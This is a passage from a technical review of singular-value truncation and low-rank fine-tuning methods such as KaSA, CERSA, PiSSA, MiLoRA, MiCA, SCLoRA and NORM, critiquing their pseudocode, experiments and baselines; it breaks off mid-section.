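The paper's appendix gives pseudocode for KaSA, and the truncation step contains an error that matters for larger models. The step keeps the first "in_features − r" components, where in_features is the number of inputs to the layer. A matrix has only as many components as its smaller dimension, so if the layer has at least r fewer outputs than inputs, the step keeps every component. The program raises no error, because Python allows a slice to run past the end of an array.

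RoBERTa-base's query and value matrices are square, so the rule works as intended there, and the problem doesn't affect the sweep or the ablation. The commonsense experiments used r = 32 and adapted five types of matrix, several of them rectangular. For Llama 3 8B the pseudocode gives:

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Components | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32 |
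| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| MLP input (up-projection) | 4,096 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 32 |
| MLP output (down-projection) | 14,336 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

Three of the five types would keep all their components. In the instruction-following experiments, which adapted only query and value matrices with r = 8, truncation would affect only the query matrices in Llama 3 8B. It would remove 8 of the 4,096 components in each, or about six billionths of the energy in a random matrix of that size. Truncation could then hardly explain KaSA's lead over LoRA on that model. The same would apply to Mistral 7B, whose attention matrices have the same shapes.

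The published results have this problem only if the code that produced them does. In Wang and colleagues' repository, the working version is in layer.py, a file in their modified copy of Hugging Face's PEFT library. That version must differ from the pseudocode in at least one way, because the pseudocode also multiplies the inputs by an untransposed update, which fails for any matrix that isn't square. It may therefore handle truncation differently too. A user can check by loading a model with KaSA and subtracting a frozen value matrix from the original. The difference should have rank r, and if it is zero, the code has deleted nothing. Subtracting r from the number of singular values, instead of from the number of inputs, fixes the problem.

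The pseudocode for L₃ also needs a correction. It multiplies U and V by their transposes in the wrong order, so for a 768 × 768 weight matrix it compares a 768 × 768 product of rank 8 with the full identity matrix. As a result, neither of the two terms can fall below √760, or about 27.6. The penalty is still smallest when the columns are perpendicular and have length one, but it pulls towards that minimum more weakly than the paper's formula does. Values of γ tuned with one version will not carry over to the other.

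Wang and colleagues also attribute KaSA's faster inference, 1.45 times as fast as LoRA on RoBERTa-base, to the lower rank of the frozen matrix. But the pseudocode multiplies the remaining components back together, so the lower rank saves no computation. Differences in implementation or measurement are a more likely explanation. PiSSA and MiLoRA split the matrix in the same way and differ only in which components they train, yet PiSSA took 0.0108 seconds per batch and MiLoRA took 0.0165. KaSA fell between them at 0.0119 seconds. Training with KaSA was modestly slower than with LoRA. An epoch took 20% longer on RoBERTa-base and 2% longer on Llama 3 8B.

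### KaSA as a baseline

Later work has begun to use KaSA as a baseline. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that their method, FARSS, outperforms LoRA, CorDA and KaSA across several models and tasks, and better balances learning the new task with preserving existing knowledge. FARSS gives smaller adapter ranks to early layers, which its developers consider critical for general knowledge, and larger ranks to late ones. It also chooses the adapter's starting directions by combining singular values with statistics on the layer's activations and gradients.

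KaSA's truncation ignores those statistics, so the result fits the earlier evidence that raw singular values are a poor guide to importance. But FARSS also distributes the adapter ranks differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the result is due to the statistics. It also does not test whether KaSA would have done better or worse with its deleted components put back, because it only includes the complete KaSA method.

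## Removing the same components before and after fine-tuning

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, three physicists at Leipzig University, compared removing the same components from BERT before and after fine-tuning. Their experiment is the closest substitute for the comparison missing from the work on KaSA. They first described it in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024), and the final version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, as *Small Singular Values Matter*.

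### One cut at two times

BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on it five times, each time with different random initial weights in the small output layer that BERT needs for a new task. The five models averaged 73.6% accuracy on the validation questions. Answering "yes" every time would score about 62%, so even if removing components made the model useless, its accuracy would fall by only about 12 points.

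They sorted the singular components of each matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups, or about 77 per group in BERT. They then deleted one group at a time from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values greatly reduced accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning changed the final accuracy by no more than the variation among the five runs. Deleting it after fine-tuning lowered accuracy significantly, and *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can then be the third most influential of the ten, ahead of seven groups with larger singular values.

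The cut before fine-tuning resembles KaSA's but is much larger, deleting about 77 components from every matrix, where KaSA deletes eight from two types of matrix. If those components were mostly harmful noise, deleting them should have visibly improved the fine-tuned model, and it did not. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, though, because BoolQ has 3,270 validation questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is close to the 1.1-point average gain that KaSA reports on GLUE.

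Timing also matters when the removed directions are not singular components. Staats and colleagues repeated the experiment with directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and removed those directions from the vectors passing between layers. Removing the lowest-ranked directions before fine-tuning again did no visible harm, but after fine-tuning they mattered more than three of the higher-ranked groups. Ranking directions by activations alone therefore doesn't make it safe to remove the lowest-ranked ones after fine-tuning.

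### Idle or rebuilt

There are two possible explanations for why removing the smallest components before fine-tuning was harmless. The components may have contributed nothing that BoolQ requires, or they may have been useful and fine-tuning made up for their loss.

Final accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, a layer might have the matrix diag(3, 0.05) when the task needs the second number to be 0.15. Fine-tuning then has to raise that number by 0.10, or by 0.15 if the small component was deleted first, and both models can end up identical. Deleting the component after fine-tuning removes the 0.15 in either case. All of this is true whether the original 0.05 was useful or useless.

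Fine-tuning can also compensate for deleted components by changing another matrix or layer. A LoRA adapter is less able to do this. At rank 8, it can restore at most 8 of the 77 components deleted from a matrix, so deleting them before training may hurt a model trained with LoRA even if it doesn't hurt one that is fully fine-tuned.

Whether the removed components were idle has to be tested on the pretrained model right after the cut, before training can repair anything. *Small Singular Values Matter* does this by measuring perplexity in Pythia-410M, a language model nearly four times the size of BERT. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle, so small components were in use before any fine-tuning. This favors the explanation that fine-tuning rebuilds what was lost over the explanation that the components were idle, although a component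 can help to predict ordinary text and still be useless for BoolQ. Pythia-410M is also small by current standards, and the size of the effect may differ in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Recomputing the singular values after fine-tuning the truncated BERT would take little compute and would show whether training rebuilt the removed components. If the bottom tenth is still close to zero, it did not, and the model either never needed those components for BoolQ or learned to compensate for their loss. Staats and colleagues found that fine-tuning an intact BERT leaves its singular values almost unchanged. The same amount of training therefore seems unlikely to restore 77 components per matrix to their former size, and compensation seems more likely than full reconstruction. The code for *Small Singular Values Matter* is public, so this is easy to test.

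### What the late cut shows

Staats and colleagues take the damage from removing the smallest components after fine-tuning as evidence that those components store much of what a model learns during fine-tuning. They use this to explain why Hsu and colleagues found in 2022 that small singular values were crucial in models they had already fine-tuned, while LASER improved models by deleting them without any fine-tuning. They also speculate that the effects of alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, may be stored in the smallest components, so truncating an aligned model could undo them.

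The experiment does not establish this. A late cut removes whatever the components contained before fine-tuning along with anything added since. If the pretrained BERT already relied on them, deleting them would lower accuracy even if fine-tuning had changed nothing there, because no further training follows to repair the damage. A better test would return the components to their pretrained state instead of deleting them. If the columns of V are the input directions in question, the modified matrix is

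W_tuned − (W_tuned − W_pretrained)VVᵀ.

This keeps the original behavior along those directions and removes only what fine-tuning changed. If accuracy fell as far as it does after deletion, losing the learned change would explain the drop from deletion, but if accuracy stayed at 73.6%, losing the pretrained content would explain it.

The reconciliation with LASER is also too quick, because LASER deletes up to 99% of the components of one carefully chosen matrix, while this experiment deletes the smallest tenth of the components of every matrix. The experiment also doesn't test alignment, since BoolQ measures reading comprehension. The worry about alignment is reason enough for anyone truncating a chat model to measure how often it refuses harmful requests, which would test the worry directly.

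How long the model trains may matter too. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small independent project on DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), found that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning and less so after longer training. Those that mattered were mainly in the early feed-forward layers. This is weak evidence, but it suggests repeating the later removal at several points in training.

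### Which small components look trained

Staats and colleagues also asked which singular vectors in each matrix showed signs of training. In a large random matrix, the entries of a singular vector follow a normal distribution. For each singular vector in a trained matrix, they measured the largest gap between the distribution of its entries and the normal distribution, then compared it with the gaps for simulated random vectors. This gave a p-value, the probability that a random vector would show a gap at least that large. They averaged the p-values over 15 neighboring vectors because individual values vary widely.

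The singular vectors that looked least random had the largest singular values in BERT's query and attention output matrices, but the smallest in the MLP input matrices. In an attention output matrix from Llama 3.1 8B, vectors at both ends of the singular value range looked nonrandom. In BERT's first MLP input matrix, the vectors at both ends also aligned with the main directions of the layer's inputs. Their cosine with the best-matching input direction exceeded 0.5, whereas the best match between unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would be around 0.12.

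These measurements partly predicted which deletions would reduce performance. When Staats and colleagues truncated one type of matrix at a time in the fine-tuned model, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values from the MLP input matrices caused a large drop on BoolQ. The shape of these matrices may explain some of the drop, since the smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3% of the energy in a random 3,072 × 768 matrix, but less than 0.1% in a random 768 × 768 matrix. Shape is probably not the whole explanation, because BERT's MLP output matrices have the same dimensions, reversed, and Staats and colleagues report no such drop for them.

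The smallest components of the key matrices also looked trained. Deleting them had no significant effect on BoolQ but lowered performance on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Someone who had tested only BoolQ would have concluded that these components were unused. Removing components before fine-tuning might also look less harmless on a broader set of tasks.

### Weights that are random and still needed

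The opposite inference, that components which look random are safe to delete, also fails. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with all layers trained and one with the first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The first reached 53.5% accuracy and the second 46%.

They then deleted small singular values from the first two layers until they had removed 80% of the sum of the singular values. The fully trained network still scored 50%. The network with random layers fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

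The network depended on the frozen layers even though they contained no learned knowledge. A random matrix passes on information about its input in a scrambled form, spread over all its components. The later layers had learned to use that specific form, so changing the matrix made their training useless. In another pair of networks, deleting the smallest 20% of the components barely affected the one that had trained normally but significantly harmed the one whose weights had stayed close to their random initial values.

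Retraining the later layers after truncation might have repaired some of the damage, so the truncation would again look harmless in a before-and-after experiment.

### Small components that decide between likely words

No layers follow the unembedding, so none can compensate for a removed component or depend on a scrambled one, which makes a component's effect easier to trace. Xu found that deleting the unembedding's smallest components changes the logits less than random deletion does but raises the loss more. With 20% of the rank removed, the loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats higher than after random removal, depending on the model, which corresponds to a perplexity 12% to about 250% higher.

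The earlier example of "cup" and "glass" gave the reason, which two formulas make exact. Let δᵢ be the change in the logit of word i, pᵢ the word's probability and V the number of words in the vocabulary. If adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, the squared size of the change in the logits is

D = (1/V) Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)²,

summed over all pairs of words. For small changes, the effect on the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, is approximately

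F = ½ Σ pᵢpⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ)².

D counts every pair of words equally, while F weights each pair by the product of the two words' probabilities. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the odds from 50:50 to about 73:27. The same change to two very unlikely words gives the same D but barely affects the prediction.

Xu divided the unembedding's components into twenty bands by singular value and computed the ratio of F to D for each. Over most of the range, the ratio was within about a factor of two of its value for random directions. It rose steeply in the last few bands and, in all ten models, was highest in the last one, which contains the smallest 5% of components. Replacing the part of the model's final vector in this band with its average changed the most likely next word in 25 to 48% of documents. Random changes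 of the same length did so in 10 to 29%.

Exchanging components between documents gives more direct evidence that the band carries information. Xu paired documents so that the most likely next word in the donor was the second most likely in the recipient, then copied the donor's bottom-band component into the recipient. In nine of the ten models, this shifted the odds between the recipient's top two words towards the donor's word more than a random exchange did. If these components carried only noise, copying them would not have tended to favor the donor's word.

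The damage is also easy to overlook, because a spot check on a few ordinary sentences would probably find nothing wrong. For the median document, removing the smallest 5% of components raised the loss about as much as random changes of equal length. The worst-affected tenth of documents accounted for 63 to 115% of the total excess loss over random changes. The share exceeded 100% when the other documents did slightly better on average than under random changes.

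The largest components are still important. In nine models, removing the top 5% raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5%. The results also don't show that every tiny component has a function. The two Qwen models each have two or three components in the bottom band with singular values close to zero. Leaving those out of the comparison strengthened the result, so the effect came from the other small components. Across the models, the smallest 5% of components hold about 1.6 to 2.1% of the energy, far more than the roughly one millionth that KaSA's eight components would hold in a random matrix. Xu's results are therefore evidence against removing a substantial share of the rank, but they provide little evidence about a cut as small as KaSA's.

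A different ranking avoids most of the harm. Xu ordered the same components by their expected effect on the prediction, estimated from 512 documents. Removing the lowest 20% by this order did 0.28 to 1.42 nats less harm than removing the 20% with the smallest singular values, and the two sets shared at most 27% of their components. Some components of the unembedding are evidently dispensable, but their singular values do not identify them.

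### Reasoning skills across the spectrum

The BoolQ and unembedding experiments delete components and look for damage. *PALoRA* (2026), which aims to teach a model new facts without harming its reasoning, looks for useful components by adjusting them. It uses singular value fine-tuning, which gives every component a trainable multiplier zᵢ, so that a matrix becomes

z₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + z₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + zₚσₚuₚvₚᵀ.

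All directions stay fixed. After training on a skill, a multiplier far from one marks a component whose strength training found worth changing.

The skills were school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming tasks (MBPP) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Mistral 7B Instruct as a check on another architecture. A few multipliers changed a lot, and most changed little. The components with the largest changes were spread across the ranking of singular values, not concentrated at the top. If these components matter for reasoning, keeping only those with the largest singular values will delete some of them.

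The multipliers are not enough to support that conclusion. Doubling a component with a singular value of 0.1 changes the weights by the same amount as strengthening one with a singular value of 2 by 5%, but the first multiplier changes twenty times as much. Ranking by multiplier can therefore overstate the importance of small components relative to their effect on the weights. Multipliers also show which components benefit from adjustment, not necessarily which ones hold the skill. An essential component that was already at the right strength would keep a multiplier of one. A stronger test would be to delete the selected minor components and compare the drop on GSM8K with the drop from deleting the same number of unselected components of similar size.

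### Stable singular values, turning directions

The title of the BERT experiment could equally have referred to directions, because the smallest tenth of the components may not be the same before and after fine-tuning. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked both the singular values and the singular vectors through training in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen 2.5 7B, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

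One of Jin and colleagues' tasks was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. To test whether the model had learned arithmetic or only the rules of this game, they also scored it with the face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy under the original rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but rarely exceeded the early peak. On a wider set of benchmarks outside the training domain, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 and then recovered to 54.6.

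The singular values of the attention and MLP matrices barely changed in either stage, but the singular vectors rotated as accuracy fell and recovered. To separate the two influences, Jin and colleagues designed restoration experiments. In one, they put the earlier singular values back into a fine-tuned matrix and kept its new singular vectors. They conclude that the rotations, not the values, track what the model forgets and regains.

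Restoring the singular values is a weak test, though, because it changes the matrix only by as much as the values had moved, which may be very little. Any small update leaves the singular values nearly unchanged, since none can move by more than the update's spectral norm. But a small update can turn the singular vectors a long way when their singular values are close together. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 0.50 and 0.49 changes the singular values to 0.506 and 0.484, a little more than 1%, but turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 3 and 0.5 instead, the same update turns the vectors by about a quarter of a degree.

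A large matrix has hundreds or thousands of singular values in a narrow range, so even an unimportant update can rotate its minor components a great deal. Much of that rotation may only mix minor components with one another. Rotation alone is therefore not enough to identify where a model has stored something new. Jin and colleagues report that rotation correlates with performance but do not show that one causes the other.

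The sources also emphasize different parts of the spectrum. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* finds that fine-tuning can reuse the principal components largely unchanged, while the minor ones are more task-specific and need substantial adaptation. Staats and colleagues likewise found that the vectors with the largest singular values changed least in BERT. Jin and colleagues, however, propose protecting top-ranked directions during fine-tuning because they associate these directions with performance outside the training task. These findings can all be true, since a small rotation of a principal component can change a layer's output more than a large rotation of a minor one.

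For a before-and-after experiment, the practical consequence is that the two cuts should be compared as sets of directions. If the columns of V₁ are the k input directions deleted before training and those of V₂ are the k deleted after it, their overlap is

‖V₁ᵀV₂‖² / k, in the Frobenius norm.

The overlap equals 1 when both cuts remove the same subspace, even if the individual vectors have rotated within it. It averages 0.1 when the cuts remove unrelated subspaces that each span a tenth of a square matrix's dimensions. If the overlap in BERT were near 1, the damage from cutting after fine-tuning would come from directions that the cut before fine-tuning also removed. A low overlap would mean that the later cut removed directions the earlier one had kept, so comparing the two would be weaker evidence about any fixed set of components.

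## Discarding, freezing or training the small components

Instead of deleting the minor components before fine-tuning, one can freeze them, train them, or use their directions for a new update. Researchers have tried all of these, often for opposite reasons, and most report better results than LoRA.

### Discarding many components

CERSA, the memory-saving method of Ge and colleagues, sets two energy thresholds, α and β. It deletes every component beyond the share α, freezes those between β and α, and trains the rest. If the columns of U and V are the k output and input directions of the trained components, CERSA replaces those components with

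USVᵀ,

where U and V stay frozen and S is a trainable k × k matrix. S starts with the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries off the diagonal let training connect any retained input direction to any retained output direction, so S can do more than rescale components.

For a square matrix of side d, CERSA stores 2kd numbers for U and V, plus four for each entry of S: the entry, its gradient and two optimizer values. Training needs less memory than the original matrix only if the total, 2kd + 4k², is below d². In ViT-Large, where d is 1,024, k must be below about 316. Keeping 90% of the energy takes about 287 components per matrix, which brings the total to 87% of the original.

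The main experiments set α and β to 0.95 and adapt the query, key and value matrices. The baselines include *PiSSA* (2024), a LoRA variant that trains the principal components and freezes the others. The memory figures cover weights, gradients and optimizer values.

| Method | ViT-Large, eight image datasets | Memory (MB) | DeBERTaV3-base, GLUE | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90.2 | 4,630 | 88.3 | 2,814 |
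| LoRA | 87.4 | 1,230 | 88.5 | 731 |
| PiSSA | 89.2 | 1,230 | 89.5 | 731 |
| CERSA | 90.6 | 1,232 | 89.5 | 729 |

CERSA uses as much memory as LoRA in this comparison and trains about three times as many parameters. On images, 92% of its lead over LoRA comes from two datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft models. LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 9 and 14 points on those two, so a poorly chosen learning rate for LoRA may explain much of CERSA's lead.

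Ge and colleagues also ran CERSA without deleting anything, and it scored lower, with 90.6 instead of 91.0 on three image datasets with ViT-Large, and 85.2 instead of 89.0 on eight with the smaller ViT-Base. This is weak evidence that deletion helps, because unsuitable training settings are a likelier cause of the lower scores than noise in the weights. The untruncated runs trained a full-size S, which can make any change to a matrix that full fine-tuning can, yet on one set of aerial images ViT-Base scored 85.5 this way and 96.1 with full fine-tuning.

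Other runs in the same tables allow a fairer comparison. Each row below pairs two runs that train the same components. One run deletes all the remaining components, and the other freezes enough of them to retain 95% of the energy.

| Energy in the trained components | ViT-Large, others deleted | ViT-Large, others frozen | ViT-Base, others deleted | ViT-Base, others frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 88.9 |
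| 80% | 90.4 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| 50% | 88.2 | 89.5 | 79.4 | 85.8 |

Freezing the small components did at least slightly better than deleting them in every comparison, and much better when deleting them removed half the energy. Every run in the table deleted the last 5% of the energy, so the effect of freezing the smallest components is untested. A run with α = 1 and β = 0.95 would test it.

The reason to use CERSA is therefore that it saves memory. It also seems to do little harm to related abilities. After fine-tuning on one of four image datasets, accuracy on the other three fell by 17.8% with full fine-tuning and by 2.3% with LoRA, but rose by 1.5% with CERSA. Ge and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on tasks far from the model's pretraining. Image classification tests also cannot measure whether a language model would lose rare facts.

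### Starting from the largest or the smallest

PiSSA and MiLoRA both initialize the adapter with r components of W and freeze the rest. PiSSA uses the r largest, on the view that they matter most. At rank 32 in ViT-Large, this freezes 992 of a matrix's 1,024 components, including all the small ones. MiLoRA uses the r smallest, which Wang and colleagues expect to disturb pretrained knowledge less. Neither method discards any components, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. Training can then change both of the adapter's factors freely, including their directions.

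Hyowon Wi and Noseong Park compared the two with LoRA and with their own method, SCLoRA, in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*

| Method | RoBERTa-base, GLUE | Llama 2 7B, commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.40 | 77.6 |
| PiSSA | 86.32 | 73.8 |
| MiLoRA | 86.56 | 79.2 |
| SCLoRA | 87.08 | 81.0 |

PiSSA beat LoRA on ViT-Large and DeBERTaV3-base, but here it scores lower than LoRA, by almost four points on Llama 2. MiLoRA leads by 0.16 points on GLUE, and three quarters of that comes from RTE, where its lead amounts to about three questions. Its 1.6-point lead on commonsense reasoning is more substantial. The results don't support a general rule that either the largest or the smallest components are the right ones to train.

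### Training only in the minor directions

MiLoRA's adapter can drift away from the minor components. MiCA, described in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (Rüdiger and Raschka, 2026), prevents this by fixing the adapter's output directions. It keeps the whole pretrained matrix and adds an update BA, as in LoRA. The columns of B are frozen at the output directions of the r smallest components, and only A, which starts at zero, changes during training. The adapter can respond to any input, but it can change the output only along directions in which the pretrained matrix usually outputs little.

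Their main test is whether a model can learn new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten OpenAI blog posts published after its knowledge cutoff, and on paraphrases of them, then asked it 300 multiple-choice questions about the posts. To find out whether the minor directions matter, they also tried filling B with the directions of the largest components or of randomly chosen ones. The scores are averages over eight runs.

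| Variant | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 72.91 |
| Random directions | 73.75 |
| LoRA | 73.87 |
| Largest components' directions | 74.21 |
| Smallest components' directions (MiCA) | 75.63 |

The random variant is a control that most work on minor components lacks. Its result suggests that about 0.8 points of MiCA's 2.7-point gain would come from training in any fixed set of directions, leaving 1.9 points, or between five and six questions, for the minor directions. However, the largest components did slightly better than random ones, which fits poorly with the explanation that directions are easier to train the less the pretrained matrix uses them. All three variants used the settings that suited MiCA, so tuning each separately might narrow the gaps.

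The paper's abstract reports that MiCA acquires up to 5.9 times as much knowledge as LoRA. That figure comes from testing Llama 2 7B with 102 four-choice questions on a German history book. The untuned model answered 28 correctly, LoRA 30 and MiCA 40, so the ratio is based on 12 additional correct answers for MiCA and 2 for LoRA. MiCA scored the same in four runs, so its result is unlikely to be an accident of training, but LoRA had only two runs and stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

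MiCA provides evidence about the directions of the minor components. Because it leaves the pretrained components unchanged, it can't show whether they hold noise or rare facts. Rüdiger and Raschka also say that the method is not designed for teaching a model to follow instructions.

### Do minor components need the most adapting?

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, argue for the opposite choice. They found that the principal components' directions barely change during fine-tuning, and that swapping them between models tuned for different tasks lowers performance only slightly. They conclude that pretraining already provides the directions new tasks need, so fine-tuning only has to adjust how strongly the model uses them and how it combines them.

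Their method freezes every singular vector and trains a K × K block of coefficients among the K largest components. The block is much like CERSA's matrix S, but the remaining components stay in place. With K at 300 in each of the four MLP matrices of DeBERTaV3-base's last two blocks, the method trains 360,000 parameters. Its GLUE average of 86.7 is respectable for so few parameters but lower than the 88.5 for LoRA and 89.8 for PiSSA, each of which trained 1.33 million.

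In a side experiment, they moved a window of 200 components along the ranking and trained only the coefficients inside it, instead of always training the largest components. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the differences between leading, middle and trailing windows were modest. The size of the window and the choice of layers mattered more. CERSA's tests also found a small difference, with a score of 90.1 from training the larger retained components and 89.1 from training an equal number of smaller ones.

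Yet Yu and colleagues also found that on some tasks they could remove more than 90% of the trailing components with negligible effect. A component's present contents can therefore be dispensable for a task even though its directions are usable for training. (Staats and colleagues saw real damage when they removed the smallest tenth from a fine-tuned BERT. The choice of tasks, or of how many matrices to cut at once, could explain the difference.)

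Wi and Park base their claim that minor components need the most adapting on Fisher overlap, which measures whether two tasks depend on the same parameters. If fᵢ and gᵢ are parameter i's shares of the total sensitivity in the two tasks, the usual diagonal version is

overlap = √(f₁g₁) + √(f₂g₂) + …

The overlap between two tasks equals 1 if their sensitivities to the parameters have the same pattern and 0 if they depend on entirely different parameters. Wi and Park sorted RoBERTa-base's components by size, divided them into groups and rebuilt the weights from one group at a time. The overlap between pretraining text and each GLUE task fell steadily from the largest components to the smallest.

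A network rebuilt only from minor components no longer works as a language model, so its sensitivities may be poor evidence about those components in the intact model. Low overlap means only that two tasks depend on different parameters, not that training those parameters would help.

Approximating one attention matrix in DeBERTaV3-base to within 5% takes 661 of its 768 components, and Wi and Park also argue from this that minor components hold detailed information. But by the formula used earlier for KaSA's cut, a random matrix of that size would need about 657, so the count is consistent with noise as well as with information.

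SCLoRA freezes the whole pretrained matrix and adds a three-factor update like KaSA's. After each step it clips the update's singular values so that none exceeds a chosen quantile of the pretrained matrix's singular values. Wi and Park intend this to steer learning towards the minor components. However, the clip limits only the update's size, so a small update can still point along a principal direction.

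Limiting the size of the update seems to reduce forgetting. After training on commonsense reasoning, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on a collection of books rose from 6.6 to 11.4 with LoRA and to 8.3 with SCLoRA. The largest singular value of the update was 21.5 with LoRA and 8.7 with SCLoRA. This benefit does not depend on whether Wi and Park are right about the minor components.

### How opposite premises can all produce gains

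The methods differ less in practice than their premises suggest:

| Method | Minor components | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| CERSA | Deletes many | A square matrix among the retained directions |
| PiSSA | Freezes them | An adapter that starts as the largest components |
| MiLoRA | Trains the smallest | An adapter that starts as those components |
| MiCA | Freezes them and writes along their output directions | One of the adapter's two factors |
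| Method of Yu and colleagues | Freezes them | Coefficients among the largest components |
| SCLoRA | Freezes them | An adapter with capped singular values |

Only CERSA deletes any components. The other methods start from the intact model or very close to it, so their results cannot show that minor components are noise. The evidence on moving windows and MiCA's control also suggests that many sets of directions can support a useful update. If so, PiSSA and MiLoRA can both work, even if the reasons given for them conflict.

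They also take steps of very different sizes. Suppose an adapter starts from a single component, with B = √σ u and A = √σ vᵀ. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix and η is the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent changes BA by approximately

−ησ(Gvvᵀ + uuᵀG).

An adapter's first change to the weights is proportional to the singular value σ of the component it starts from. At the same learning rate, an adapter that starts from σ = 10 therefore moves about 100 times as far in its first step as one that starts from σ = 0.1. With Adam, which evens out the size of gradients, the ratio is about 10. Comparing PiSSA with MiLoRA at one learning rate is thus partly a comparison of step sizes, which fits the earlier finding of Zhang and colleagues that such adapters gain mainly from larger updates. The difference in step size might also explain why PiSSA does well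 in some papers and badly in others.

Several of these methods could fix a weakness in LoRA whether or not the small components are noise. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA adds new singular vectors that contribute heavily to the tuned matrix, while full fine-tuning makes small changes to the existing ones. CERSA cannot create directions outside those it retains, and SCLoRA limits the strength of any new direction.

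Finally, the gains are not independent. Ge and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Wi and Park report the same eight LoRA scores on GLUE for DeBERTaV3-base, apart from rounding. These scores almost certainly come from one earlier set of runs, although Ge and colleagues give the adapter rank as 32 and Wi and Park give it as 8. On commonsense reasoning, SCLoRA's 81.0 and KaSA's 81.5 are improvements on the same LoRA score of 77.6. If that baseline was poorly tuned, every method compared with it looks better than it should.

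### Cleaning the update instead

Noise can also be removed after training, and only from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. This is safer for pretrained knowledge, because even deleting all of those changes would only restore the pretrained model. *Spectral Unforgetting* applies the Gavish–Donoho threshold to the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained matrices, and needs no data. The idea is that random variation between training batches accumulates in the weights as noise. The method suits full fine-tuning better than LoRA, because a rank-16 LoRA update has only 16 nonzero singular values and therefore no broad band of noise to measure.

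Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) propose NORM, a method for LoRA, in *Fine-Tuning with Reserved Majority for Noise Reduction*. They train a rank-64 adapter in the usual way, decompose the update BA, and keep its c largest components. For each matrix, they choose the c that makes the truncated update's output directions overlap most with the principal directions of the pretrained matrix.

The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct on six tests of mathematics and programming.

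| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.4 |
| LoRA | 54.6 |
| NORM | 62.0 |

NORM scored 7.4 points higher than LoRA, but 2.6 points of that lead are due to LoRA making the model worse than it was before training. NORM improved on the starting model by 4.8 points.

It is less clear that NORM works by removing noise. On a broader set of tests, keeping each update's smallest components instead of its largest averaged 57.8, compared with 58.2 for NORM, 53.8 for the untuned model and about 52.3 for the whole LoRA update. If the small components were noise, an update made only of them should have done badly.

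In a pilot experiment on arithmetic word problems, Jiang and colleagues dropped randomly chosen columns of B and the matching rows of A, and accuracy also rose above that of the full adapter, even when only a tenth remained. They also lowered the scaling constant α, which by LoRA's formula halves the strength of whatever remains. The improvement may therefore have come from weakening an update that was too strong. Multiplying the whole adapter by a half or a quarter, with nothing removed, would test this in minutes.

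The rule for choosing c also has a problem. Each direction that an update keeps can only add to its overlap with the pretrained matrix, so the overlap should be highest when c equals the full rank and NORM removes nothing. But the printed formula always compares r directions, even when the truncated update has only c, and the software fills in the rest with arbitrary ones. A smaller c can score higher only because of these added directions, so the choice of c is partly arbitrary unless the code differs from the formula.

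Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, keep all of a LoRA update's directions and change only its singular values. They use 128 examples to estimate how the loss changes with each singular value, using the formula uᵀGv, which Sreeram and colleagues also used to speed up LASER. They then strengthen some components and weaken others, keeping the sum of the singular values constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changes 1,024 numbers.

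The most aggressive version raises or lowers a singular value, depending on which should reduce the loss. It lifted Llama 3.1 8B from 74.0% to 78.4% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. But it cut Qwen3 8B's score from 59.0% to 17.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. Because this version follows the gradient on labelled examples, it is closer to a little more training than to noise removal.

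Tian and colleagues included a control that strengthens and weakens the same numbers of components at random. Averaging the changes in score over both models and all four tasks gives:

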